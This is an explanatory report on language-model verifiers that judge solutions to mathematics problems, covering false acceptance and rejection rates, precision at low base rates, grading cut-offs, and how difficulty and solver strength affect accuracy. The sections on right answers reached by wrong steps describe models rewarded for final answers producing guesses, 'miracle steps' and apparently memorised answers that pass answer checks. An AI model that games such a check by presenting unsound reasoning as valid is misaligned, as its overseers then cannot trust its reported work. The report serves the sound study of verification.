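# Using language models to judge whether solutions to hard problems are correct

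## What a language-model verifier does and how its mistakes are counted

A language-model verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution, then accepts or rejects the solution. Demand for verifiers has grown because models write solutions faster than experts can read them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. They could not have graded every output themselves, so they had the agent's own verifier narrow the outputs to 212 before grading. Developers also use verifiers to pick the best of many attempts at one problem, or to supply the reward when training a model.

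In this report, the solver is the model or person that wrote the solution. A candidate solution is one whose correctness nobody yet knows. The verdict is the verifier's output, either accept or reject. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers or with experts' grades.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give a conveniently small example. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars. Netflix will cost him 10 dollars a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20 percent off for taking both. How much does he save? The candidate solution prices the bundle at 80 percent of 10 dollars, which is 8, adds Netflix to get 18, and concludes that Tim saves 42 dollars. The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, yes or no. The verifier goes through the solution step by step and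 marks the price of the bundle as wrong: two services at 10 dollars come to 20, and the discount brings that to 16. Its verdict is No. (Tim saves 34 dollars. The solution ignores the word "each".)

Prompts for harder problems have the same parts. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge proofs of olympiad problems. In their simplest prompt, they asked for a written analysis, stated that a correct solution must be logically sound and reach the right final answer, and required the verdict to be either CORRECT or INCORRECT. They gave the models no answer key, reference solution or marking scheme, which is called reference-free verification.

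### Four kinds of checker

In most of what follows, the verifier is a general-purpose language model, prompted with instructions in ordinary language and given no further training. Three other tools do related work but fail in different ways.

A trained scoring model is a language model fine-tuned on solutions labeled right or wrong so that it outputs a numerical score. On Tim's problem, the scoring model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999 out of 1.

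An answer-comparing program extracts the final answer and tests whether it equals a known one. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of checkers' errors and found that on mathematics these programs almost never accept a wrong answer but reject roughly 7 to 14 percent of right ones. Differences in format and notation cause much of this over-rejection. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Such programs also require a known answer and do not check the solution's reasoning.

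A formal proof checker, such as Lean, mechanically confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language. It certifies only the formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model may also find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, often because Lean's library lacks the standard results the argument relies on.

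A prompted verifier is appealing because it needs neither a known answer nor a formal language, but it can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a language-model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A program that compares answers accepted no wrong solutions on the same set and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones.

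A verifier is weak if its acceptance makes a solution more likely to be correct without settling the matter. This definition covers two uses of the word. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, apply it to prompted judges and scoring models whose scores are noisy and inconsistent and which often pass wrong answers. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, distinguish a weak check, which uses few resources and can be wrong, from a strong check, which uses many and whose verdict is final. "Weak" describes how strong the verdict is as evidence, so a very capable model can still be a weak verifier.

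### From trained scorers to models that reason first

Much of the later work builds on *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected 8,500 grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and trained a solver on part of the dataset. The solver then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The researchers labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the solver wrote 100 candidates per problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The researchers acknowledged that their labels were flawed because some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A verifier much smaller than the solver still worked well,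 and they suspected that it relied more on coarse cues than on a thorough check.

A scorer of this sort does not use a language model's ability to write, so Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers to write out a check before answering Yes or No. They averaged the results of 32 checks per solution and picked the candidate with the highest average, which raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. At the time, a model that was only prompted to verify solutions did worse than a trained verifier.

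By the following year that ranking had reversed, at least for the strongest models. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade, step by step, 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems, most of them at olympiad level. GPT-5, with only a prompt, reached 89.7 percent balanced accuracy on whole solutions (50 percent is chance), while the best of the trained step-scorers reached 66.8. GPT-5 is also a far more capable model than any of the scorers, and Llama 3.3 70B with a prompt reached only 57.0, so the comparison does not show that prompting is a better method than training. But it explains why current work mostly uses general models that write out their reasoning and then give a binary verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these models generative verifiers.

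### When checking is easier than solving

Cobbe and colleagues assumed that verifying a solution is simpler than generating one. This is clearly true for some problems, such as factoring. The mathematician John D. Cook writes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, yet checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The two primes are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a fixed routine can test without any information about how the solver found it.

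In theoretical computer science, any exact check also gives a way to solve the problem, because one can try candidates until one passes. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes, the difference between solving and checking is then the computation the search requires, and whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question.

For other tasks, checking a solution is no easier than producing one. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as computing it, and that reading someone else's program can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Checking a competition answer is trivial with an answer key, but important hard problems usually don't have one.

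Long proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are among these harder cases. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, rather than for a graph or polynomial that a computer could test. They say such problems have no generator–verifier gap, which is true of prose proofs but not of proofs already written in Lean, which are easy to check. A prose proof is correct only if every step holds, and its author leaves steps out. Naik and colleagues say that ambiguities, implicit assumptions and leaps in reasoning make errors hard to find. To judge a leap, the verifier has to work out whether something fills it, which means solving part of the problem. This takes human experts a long time too. The 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours to annotate, or more than two and a half hours each. We also can't assume that models are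 better at checking than at solving, because *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work on cases where they appear to be better at generating than at verifying.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" in a second sense, to mean the share of problems on which at least one of several attempts is correct, minus the share on which the verification method picks a correct one.

### The four outcomes

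A candidate solution is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. We use t for the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and f for the share of wrong solutions that it accepts.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | correct acceptance, rate t | false rejection, rate 1 − t |
| Solution is wrong | false acceptance, rate f | correct rejection, rate 1 − f |

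The false acceptance rate is f, and the false rejection rate is 1 − t. Each is a share of one row of the table, so neither depends on how many candidates were correct.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's success rates on correct and wrong solutions, (t + 1 − f) / 2. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because wrong solutions often outnumber correct ones. If 95 of 100 candidates are wrong, a useless verifier that rejects everything has a plain accuracy of 95 percent but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

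Papers differ in what they mean by "positive". For Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is a wrong response that the checker rewards. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) likewise defines a false negative as the rejection of a proof that experts had verified. For Naik and colleagues, however, the positive case is an error in the proof, so a false negative is a flawed proof that the verifier accepted. They report that small open models have false negative rates 13.3 percentage points higher on average than frontier models, with nearly equal false positive rates. This means that the small models accept more flawed proofs, though a reader assuming the usual convention would think they reject more correct ones. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion, and balanced accuracy is the same under either convention.

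### How much an acceptance is worth

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is what someone relying on an accepted solution needs to know. It is easy to confuse with 1 − f, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects. If a verifier accepts only 15 percent of wrong solutions, most of the solutions it accepts can still be wrong.

The missing ingredient is the base rate b, the share of candidates that are correct before any checking. Take N candidates. Of these, bN are correct, and the verifier accepts btN of them. The other (1 − b)N are wrong, and it accepts (1 − b)fN of those. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances, N cancels:

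precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Now take a verifier with t = 0.90 and f = 0.15, the example verifier from here on. It is a good one. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5 percent, and the highest average that Naik and colleagues measured on olympiad proofs, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 87.7. Here is what it does with 10,000 candidate solutions:

| Base rate | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision |
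|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 750 | 86% |
| 5% | 450 | 1,425 | 24% |
| 1% | 90 | 1,485 | 6% |

The verifier is the same in every row, and only the proportion of wrong solutions changes. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by t / f, which is 6 here, so even odds become 6 to 1 and odds of 1 to 99 become 6 to 99. When the base rate is below one in seven, most of the solutions the example verifier accepts are wrong. Its rejections become more trustworthy as the base rate falls. At a base rate of 5 percent, only 50 of the 8,125 solutions it rejects are correct.

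The formula also shows why reducing f should come first. At a base rate of 5 percent, raising t from 0.90 to 1.00 lifts precision from 24 to 26 percent, while halving f instead lifts it to 39 percent. Balanced accuracy does not capture this difference. A verifier with t = 0.99 and f = 0.24 and another with t = 0.76 and f = 0.01 both score 87.5 percent, but at that base rate the first has a precision of 18 percent and the second 80 percent.

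If anything, the table overstates how well the verifier does on hard problems, because it holds t at 0.90 throughout. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept a smaller share of correct solutions as problems get harder, so t tends to fall along with b.

The Erdős project shows the effect in practice. Of the 212 responses that passed the agent's verifier, human mathematicians could definitely mark 200 as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, a precision of 31.5 percent, and only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Feng and colleagues do not report grades for the other 488 problems, so the false rejection rate is unknown. The false acceptance rate, counting one response per problem, is at least 137 out of 625, or 22 percent. That minimum assumes the verifier was right to reject all 488, and any correct solution among them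 would raise the rate.

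## What an acceptance should certify when wrong steps reach a right answer

The rates t and f depend on which solutions count as correct, and researchers define correctness differently. Some count any solution with the right final answer as correct, while others also require sound reasoning or a full proof. The same verifier can therefore look good under one definition and poor under another.

### Four standards

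Accepting a solution can mean vouching for any of four things:

- The final answer is right: every value it gives is a correct one.
- Every step is valid: it follows from the problem and the steps before it.
- The proof is complete: its steps, if valid, would establish everything the problem asks for.
- The answer includes all the solutions.

Suppose the problem is to find every real x with x² = 2x. The solutions are 0 and 2. Here are four candidate solutions:

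| Candidate solution | Right answer | Valid steps | Complete proof | All solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that 2 works and stops | yes | yes | no | no |
| Checks that 0 and 2 work and stops | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Factors into x(x + 2) = 0, concludes that x is 0 or 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Factors into x(x − 2) = 0, concludes that x is 0 or 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An answer key listing both roots would catch the candidate that stops at 2, but it could not tell the other three apart.

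In practice, the boundary between valid and complete is blurry because solutions can have justification gaps, which are claims that may be true but that the solution does not adequately support. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, count a gap as faulty reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, count an omitted derivation as an error only if the claim itself is false. The instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) define an error as a concrete mistake, such as a miscalculation, and have a separate label for answers that omit something the question requires, such as a case.

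Researchers also disagree about mistakes that the solver later corrects. Yeadon and colleagues mark the earliest false statement even if the solver later repairs it. The scoring rules of *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, allow an explicitly corrected slip but not an unresolved contradiction in a required argument. Under the same rules, a correct formula is not enough if the question also requires its derivation.

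Any of these choices can be reasonable, but the verifier's prompt has to state the same standard as the labels researchers use to test it. For "find all" problems, one of the prompts that Naik and colleagues used tells the verifier to check whether the solution proves that there are no other answers, so a verifier following it should reject the candidate that checks 0 and 2 and stops. If the labels come from final answers, that rejection counts as a mistake. If the prompt instead covers only the answer and the labels come from experts who read the whole proof, accepting the candidate counts as a mistake. The verifier followed its prompt in both cases, so a better model would not remove these apparent errors.

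### Two errors that cancel

Here is a candidate solution to 3 − 2(x − 4) = 5:

3 − 2x − 8 = 5

−2x = 5 − 3 − 8

x = 3

The candidate solution has − 8 where expanding the bracket should give + 8. It then moves the − 8 to the right-hand side without changing its sign. The two sign errors cancel, so the final answer, 3, is right.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare with the known answer | passes |
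| Solve the original equation afresh | passes: x = 3 |
| Substitute 3 into the original equation | passes: 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Substitute 3 into 3 − 2x − 8 = 5 | fails: −11 is not 5 |
| Solve 3 − 2x − 8 = 5 correctly | fails: x = −5 |

Only the checks that use a line from the middle of the solution reveal that something is wrong.

Another test is to change the constants and see whether the method still gives the right answer, which here it always does. For any equation a − b(x − c) = d, with b not zero, correct algebra leads to −bx = d − a − bc. The candidate's method gives a − bx − bc = d, then moves −bc across without changing its sign, which leads to the same equation. The wrong expansion gives a wrong answer only when no later error cancels it. Asked to evaluate 3 − 2(x − 4) at x = 0, the same solver would get −5 instead of 11.

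In an old joke, someone simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it to illustrate a numerical coincidence in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. The rule is false and soon fails on other numbers. Striking out the sixes in 16/65 gives 1/5, but the true value is about 0.246. Trying new numbers is therefore a good test for coincidences, but it can miss errors that cancel systematically.

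It also matters what a verifier checks about each line. The line −2x = 5 − 3 − 8 is true of the original equation but doesn't follow from the line above it. Checking whether each line is true for x = 3 will find one error, while checking whether each line follows from the previous one will find both. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, take the stricter approach. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of states and accepts a step only if its stated justification accounts for the whole change, even when the new state is true.

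Automatic algebra checks may miss the error. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that extracts mathematical claims from a solution as the model writes it and tests each identity separately. It could have caught the error if the solver had written −2(x − 4) = −2x − 8. But the program skips any equation whose two sides contain different symbols, so it would skip 3 − 2x − 8 = 5, where x appears on only one side.

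Models do make cancelling errors. One problem in Guo and colleagues' dataset concerns a station that uses one of four passwords each week, chosen at random from the three it did not use the week before. If it uses password A in week 1, what is the probability that it uses A in week 7? The solver derived the recurrence P(n+1) = (1 − P(n))/3 and worked through the weeks correctly to 61/243. It then checked this with a general formula, 1/4 + (9/4)(−1/3)ⁿ. The plus sign before 9/4 should be a minus. Next it treated (−1/3)⁷ as positive, which cancelled the first mistake and gave 61/243 again. (At n = 1 the formula gives a probability of −1/2, so testing it once would have exposed it.)

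Guo and colleagues classed this solution as flawed, which is correct under the "every step is valid" standard. But the week-by-week calculation is sound and is enough to answer the question, so whether a verifier should accept the solution depends on the standard used.

### How often this happens

Guo and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then judged the reasoning in three rounds, with a different annotator each time. The models got 117 answers right, but the annotators judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those, or 49.6 percent. The share was 57.7 percent on problems from a public training dataset, 53.8 percent on preliminary problems from the Chinese olympiad, and zero out of 13 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

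Among the flawed solutions in the dataset, the annotators attributed 59.8 percent mainly to logical fallacies and 34.1 percent to guessing. In a typical guess, a solver asked to find all non-negative integers m and n with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m² tried small values of n, found that only n = 0 worked, and declared m = n = 0 the only solution. That answer is correct, but the solver had not proved it. Another solver, adding up the roots of an equation, summed 1, 5, 9 and about 6.2 and reported the right answer of about 12, although those numbers add up to about 21.2.

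Mang and colleagues found something similar in a small model that they had trained with rewards for right final answers. Annotators judged 152 of its 403 right-answer solutions unsound, or 38 percent. The researchers sorted such solutions into six types:

| Type | Count |
|---|---|
| Operation used without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 |
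| General rule inferred from a few cases | 21 |
| "Miracle step": a sudden jump to the right expression | 21 |
| Unproven assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

Cancelling errors belong to the last type, but the researchers did not count them separately.

Part of the explanation may be that models can recall answers without deriving them. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without showing any working, the right answer was among its top 64 guesses for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83 percent for problems where it had produced a miracle step, against 63 percent for the other types. The researchers suspect memorisation but acknowledge the link is only a correlation.

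Newer models seem to do better, at least in physics. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16 percent) contained a false step. In most of these, the argument was still valid. Eight errors were in explorations or were later repaired, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the result. In one of these slips, the model used a wrong factor, always 1 or −1, in two parts of a formula, and multiplying the parts together cancelled it. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

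The 16 percent and 50 percent figures are not directly comparable because the subjects and solvers differ, and Guo and colleagues also count unsupported leaps as flaws. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives a third figure of 35 percent for 300 solutions by leading models in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with mathematics highest at 46 percent. But its dataset was built to include more suspected shortcuts than usual, so these percentages do not estimate how often models take them. The studies support the conclusions that the problem was common in the models of 2025 and that, in recent models, a false step behind a right answer is often harmless.

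### Whether verifiers notice

Nobody appears to have published a test that isolates cancelling errors. Saldivar and Slivinski planted errors in 95 proofs, but the kinds they report are arithmetic errors, hidden premises, fabricated citations and misapplied theorems. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) comes a little closer. In one of its tests, a model writes a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and an evaluator has to notice. However, the errors in the explanation need not cancel.

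*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audits a metric that credits a solution only if a judge model also accepts its reasoning. The researchers inserted errors into solutions and measured how often three judges still accepted them. The two kinds of error that left the final answer right barely changed acceptance. Replacing only the final number, with the reasoning left intact, cut acceptance to 18 percent for the judge V4-Flash, 34 percent for Qwen3.6 and 71 percent for R1-distill. When the researchers carried the wrong number through the whole solution, acceptance rose to 25 percent for V4-Flash and 54 percent for Qwen3.6. A judge that was following the mathematics would have accepted fewer of these solutions, because more of each one was wrong.

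Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in solutions without giving them the correct answer. On average, the models flagged about half of the 24 right-answer solutions that contained a false step, but they also flagged about a third of the clean solutions. Their balanced accuracy on solutions with right answers was 58.6 percent, and telling them the correct answer raised it only to 59.7 percent. These averages include some weak models, and 24 solutions is a small sample.

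Mang and colleagues got a much better result with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they gave the known answer and a description of the six types of unsound solution, including errors that cancel. Among solutions with the right answer, it passed only 9 of the 304 that annotators had judged unsound, though it also rejected 93 of 555 sound ones. Its agreement with the annotators may overstate its accuracy, because Gemini had drafted the categories and the annotators could consult language models. Still, the result suggests that verifiers can find many of these flaws when the prompt describes them.

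Left to themselves, verifiers may settle for confirming the answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes an evaluator that solved a word problem independently, found that the student's answer of 19 hours was correct, and then dismissed the student's scrambled steps as merely "not ideal". On the equation with two sign errors, solving afresh would give the same false reassurance. (Verifiers that fill a solution's gaps themselves are a related problem, which a later section covers.)

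### What final-answer labels reward

If researchers label solutions by their final answers, a solution that reaches the right answer despite two sign errors counts as correct. A verifier is then credited for accepting it and charged with a false rejection if it finds the errors and rejects it. *SLMJury* (2026), for example, scored small judge models against a program that checks answers. It mentions judges rejecting solutions with unusual derivations, and those rejections count as errors because the answers were right. Such labels cannot show whether a judge was too strict or had found a real flaw.

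The counts from Guo and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Of 146 solutions, 58 had right answers and sound reasoning, 59 had right answers and unsound reasoning, and 29 had wrong answers. Imagine two verifiers, one that only compares final answers and another that judges reasoning perfectly:

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy with final-answer labels | Balanced accuracy with reasoning labels |
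|---|---|---|
| Only compares answers | 100% | 66.5% |
| Judges reasoning perfectly | 74.8% | 100% |

When solutions are labeled correct by their final answers alone, the perfect judge of reasoning appears to reject half of all correct solutions, because it rejects those that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Anyone using those labels to choose between it and a judge that checks only answers would pick the wrong one, unless they need only the answer.

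Even when a test set labels the reasoning, a verifier can score well by checking only the answers if right answers with bad reasoning are rare. On the physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues calculate that comparing answers would reach a balanced accuracy of 88.8 percent while missing all 24 false steps behind right answers. All eight of their models scored lower than that without the answer. A test of whether a verifier checks reasoning therefore needs a separate score for solutions whose answers are right.

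### Missing solutions

Substituting an answer into the original problem shows that it works, but not that it is the only one. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) gives an example from a system that solves mathematics problems and checks its own answers. The system proposed a = 2 for a problem whose full answer is a = 0 or a = 2. The answer passed because 2 satisfies the conditions, and substituting only 2 could not reveal that 0 was missing.

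Yin expresses the difference in logical terms. Let P(x) mean that x solves the problem, and let C be the set of proposed answers. Substitution tests whether every member of C satisfies P. Showing that no solution is missing requires proving the converse, that everything satisfying P is in C, and neither statement implies the other.

Testing more values can show that a solution set is complete only if the possible values are finite and the check covers them all. In a run of 20 problems, Yin's system tested a sample of values and wrongly passed three answers, each time because the sample missed the value that would have exposed the error. The check that worked used an algebra program to compute the whole solution set and compare it with the claimed one. In the example, the answer fails immediately because {2} and {0, 2} differ. This check is possible only for problems the program can solve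 completely, such as polynomial equations of low degree. For harder problems, the verifier has to look for an argument in the solution that rules out all other values.

Missing solutions often come from a step that looks harmless. Dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2 and loses the solution x = 0. If the problem asked only for positive solutions, the same division would be valid. A verifier therefore has to know exactly what the problem asks for before it can judge the step.

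### Turning grades into labels

Experts usually grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7, so researchers have to choose a cut-off before they can compare the grades with verdicts. Naik and colleagues used three datasets, two of them graded on this scale, and counted only a 7 as correct on those two. When they also counted a 6 as correct on one of them, the balanced accuracy of most models shifted. Their method of combining several prompts helped with either cut-off.

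An invented example shows what changes. Suppose a verifier judges 100 proofs:

| Expert grade | Proofs | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 27 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 or below | 60 | 6 |

If only proofs graded 7 count as correct, the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct proofs and 17 percent of wrong ones, for a precision of 69 percent. If proofs graded 6 also count, it accepts 82.5 percent of correct proofs and 10 percent of wrong ones, for a precision of 85 percent. Balanced accuracy is 86 percent either way, but the share of proofs that count as correct rises from 30 to 40 percent.

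The right cut-off depends on what happens to an accepted proof. If nobody will look at it again, only a 7 should count as correct. If an expert will read it and can repair small flaws, it makes sense to count a 6 as well, since rejecting a nearly finished proof could waste good work. The verifier's prompt should match the cut-off. Under one prompt in Naik and colleagues' final set, the verifier should tolerate small gaps that are trivial to fill, which fits the looser cut-off better than the strict one they mainly used. Under another, it should accept only proofs that deserve a 7.

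## Choosing the verifier model for the solver and the problems

A verifier's acceptance rates t and f depend on the problems and the solver, so a model that checks one solver's work well may be nearly useless on another's. Two large studies from 2025 measured this. Zhou and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the solver, while *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models checking their own work with models checking each other's. Newer models have since surpassed all the models in both studies. Tests from 2026 support most of the patterns the studies found, but few of those tests include the latest models.

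Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both solver and verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and consisted of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers used the average success rate to measure each problem's difficulty. They picked eight attempts from each set of 64 for the verifiers to judge, four right and four wrong where possible. They labelled attempts by final answer, so "correct" in their results means only that the answer was right.

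### Harder problems raise false rejection

As problems got harder, verifiers accepted a steadily smaller share of correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. This held in all three subject areas and, in mathematics, with two other prompts and a larger model. The thinking versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which reason at length before answering, accepted a smaller share of correct solutions and also rejected a smaller share of wrong ones as problems got harder.

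Verifiers can reject correct solutions to hard problems, probably because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct solution that disagrees with it.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. How likely are the bags to end up with the same contents? Bob's bag briefly holds six balls, two of them the same colour, and returning either of those two works, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, acting as verifier, decided that Bob had to return the very ball Alice had moved, put the probability at 1/5 and rejected the solution. (One particular ball out of six would give 1/6, so the 1/5 did not follow even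 from its own argument.)

Another model reviewed GPT-4o's written checks and found mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions in 39.1 percent of false rejections on the hard set. That is a large share, but it leaves most false rejections unexplained, and even when GPT-4o made such a mistake, it may not have caused the rejection.

A simplified verifier shows why difficulty affects t so much more than f. Suppose it does nothing but solve the problem and compare final answers, and the problem has one right answer. Let s be the probability that it solves the problem, whichever candidate it is judging. Let m be the probability that, when it goes wrong, it gives the same wrong answer as a wrong candidate. Then:

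t = s

f = (1 − s)m

As problems get harder, s falls, and so t falls too. But f stays low as long as two wrong answers rarely match, which is usual when the answer could be any number. Wrong answers match much more often in multiple-choice questions. If there are three options and the verifier never finds the right one, t is 0. If the verifier and the solver each pick one of the two wrong options at random, f is 1/2 and balanced accuracy is 25 percent, worse than tossing a coin. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50 percent on hard reasoning questions, and they explain it this way.

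More recently, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, judge the answers of smaller solvers on three mathematics sets. From the easiest set to the hardest, it accepted 86.7, 60.8 and 25.0 percent of correct answers, but never more than 5.2 percent of wrong ones. Some of that drop probably comes from the strict line-by-line check the researchers required, because the same model identified many more correct answers when it could judge freely.

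*VerifierBench* (2026) tested a different task, in which 19 models wrote programs to check whether AI agents had completed their work. GPT-6 Astra came first, but every model's programs wrongly rejected work more often than they wrongly accepted it. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 30 to 79 percent of valid work and accepted 4 to 21 percent of invalid work.

### Strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch

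The solver's strength mainly affects how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the wrong answers came from the same problems.

In another of their examples, Paul and Jesse each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the problem is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose odd primes (probability 25/36) or both choose 2 (probability 1/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

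Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added up all of them, including the one it had just labeled odd, and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B found the contradiction and calculated the correct answer, 13/18. On the same problem, GPT-4o wrote early on that both numbers had to be odd, which omitted the case where both are 2. The rest of its calculation was correct and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false premise and accepted this solution, although it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama's attempt.

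A verifier can miss an error in a solution even if it can solve the problem itself. A weak solver's mistakes are often easy to see, such as contradictions, bad arithmetic or a missing answer. Zhou and colleagues found that these become rarer as solvers improve. The remaining errors, such as a missed case, are harder to find because the rest of the solution is consistent with them, so the verifier has to question a premise that everything else supports.

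*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared how well seven models' explanations helped an evaluator tell right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school problems, wrong answers from larger models such as Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick were harder to judge than those from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. There was little difference for right answers.

Better solvers also get more errors past checkers that don't read the reasoning. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on a programming benchmark whose basic tests miss some bugs. The tests passed 1.5 percent of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o.

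Iyengar found that, with trained scoring models, the effect came from using the same threshold for every solver. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scorers passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than those from Llama-3.1-8B. The scorers had given the stronger solver's work higher marks overall, and the difference disappeared when each solver got its own threshold, set so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. Something similar may happen with prompted verifiers, since Zhou and colleagues' verifiers also accepted correct solutions slightly more often when they came from stronger solvers. But an accept-or-reject verdict has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier again whenever the solver changes.

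The choice of verifier matters particularly to anyone using one to rank solvers. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports trying three cheaper models as judges of proofs, including GPT-OSS-120B, and abandoning them because they were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain solvers.

### How far a stronger verifier helps

On average, models that solve more problems also verify better, and Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship is close to a straight line. Splitting the problems by difficulty gives a less simple picture:

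| Average success of solvers | Balanced accuracy as the verifier's own solving improves |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | levels off near 65% in mathematics |
| 40–50% (medium) | rises steadily |
| 80–90% (easy) | rises steadily, then faster once the verifier solves about 90% |

On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, yet both had a balanced accuracy of roughly 70 percent as verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. A model's score as a solver is therefore useful for shortlisting verifiers but is a poor basis for the final choice.

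The 65 percent level looks like a limit of those models rather than of the task. On olympiad proofs, Naik and colleagues measured average balanced accuracies from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems and labels differ between the two studies, so comparing them doesn't show how much the limit has risen. A much smaller model can come within about 11 points of the best one, and a later section describes how several specialised prompts can close much of that gap.

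Choosing the strongest model available does not make its verdict equivalent to an expert's. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had 20 models grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Two human annotators agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and partial credit is a more demanding test than a binary verdict.

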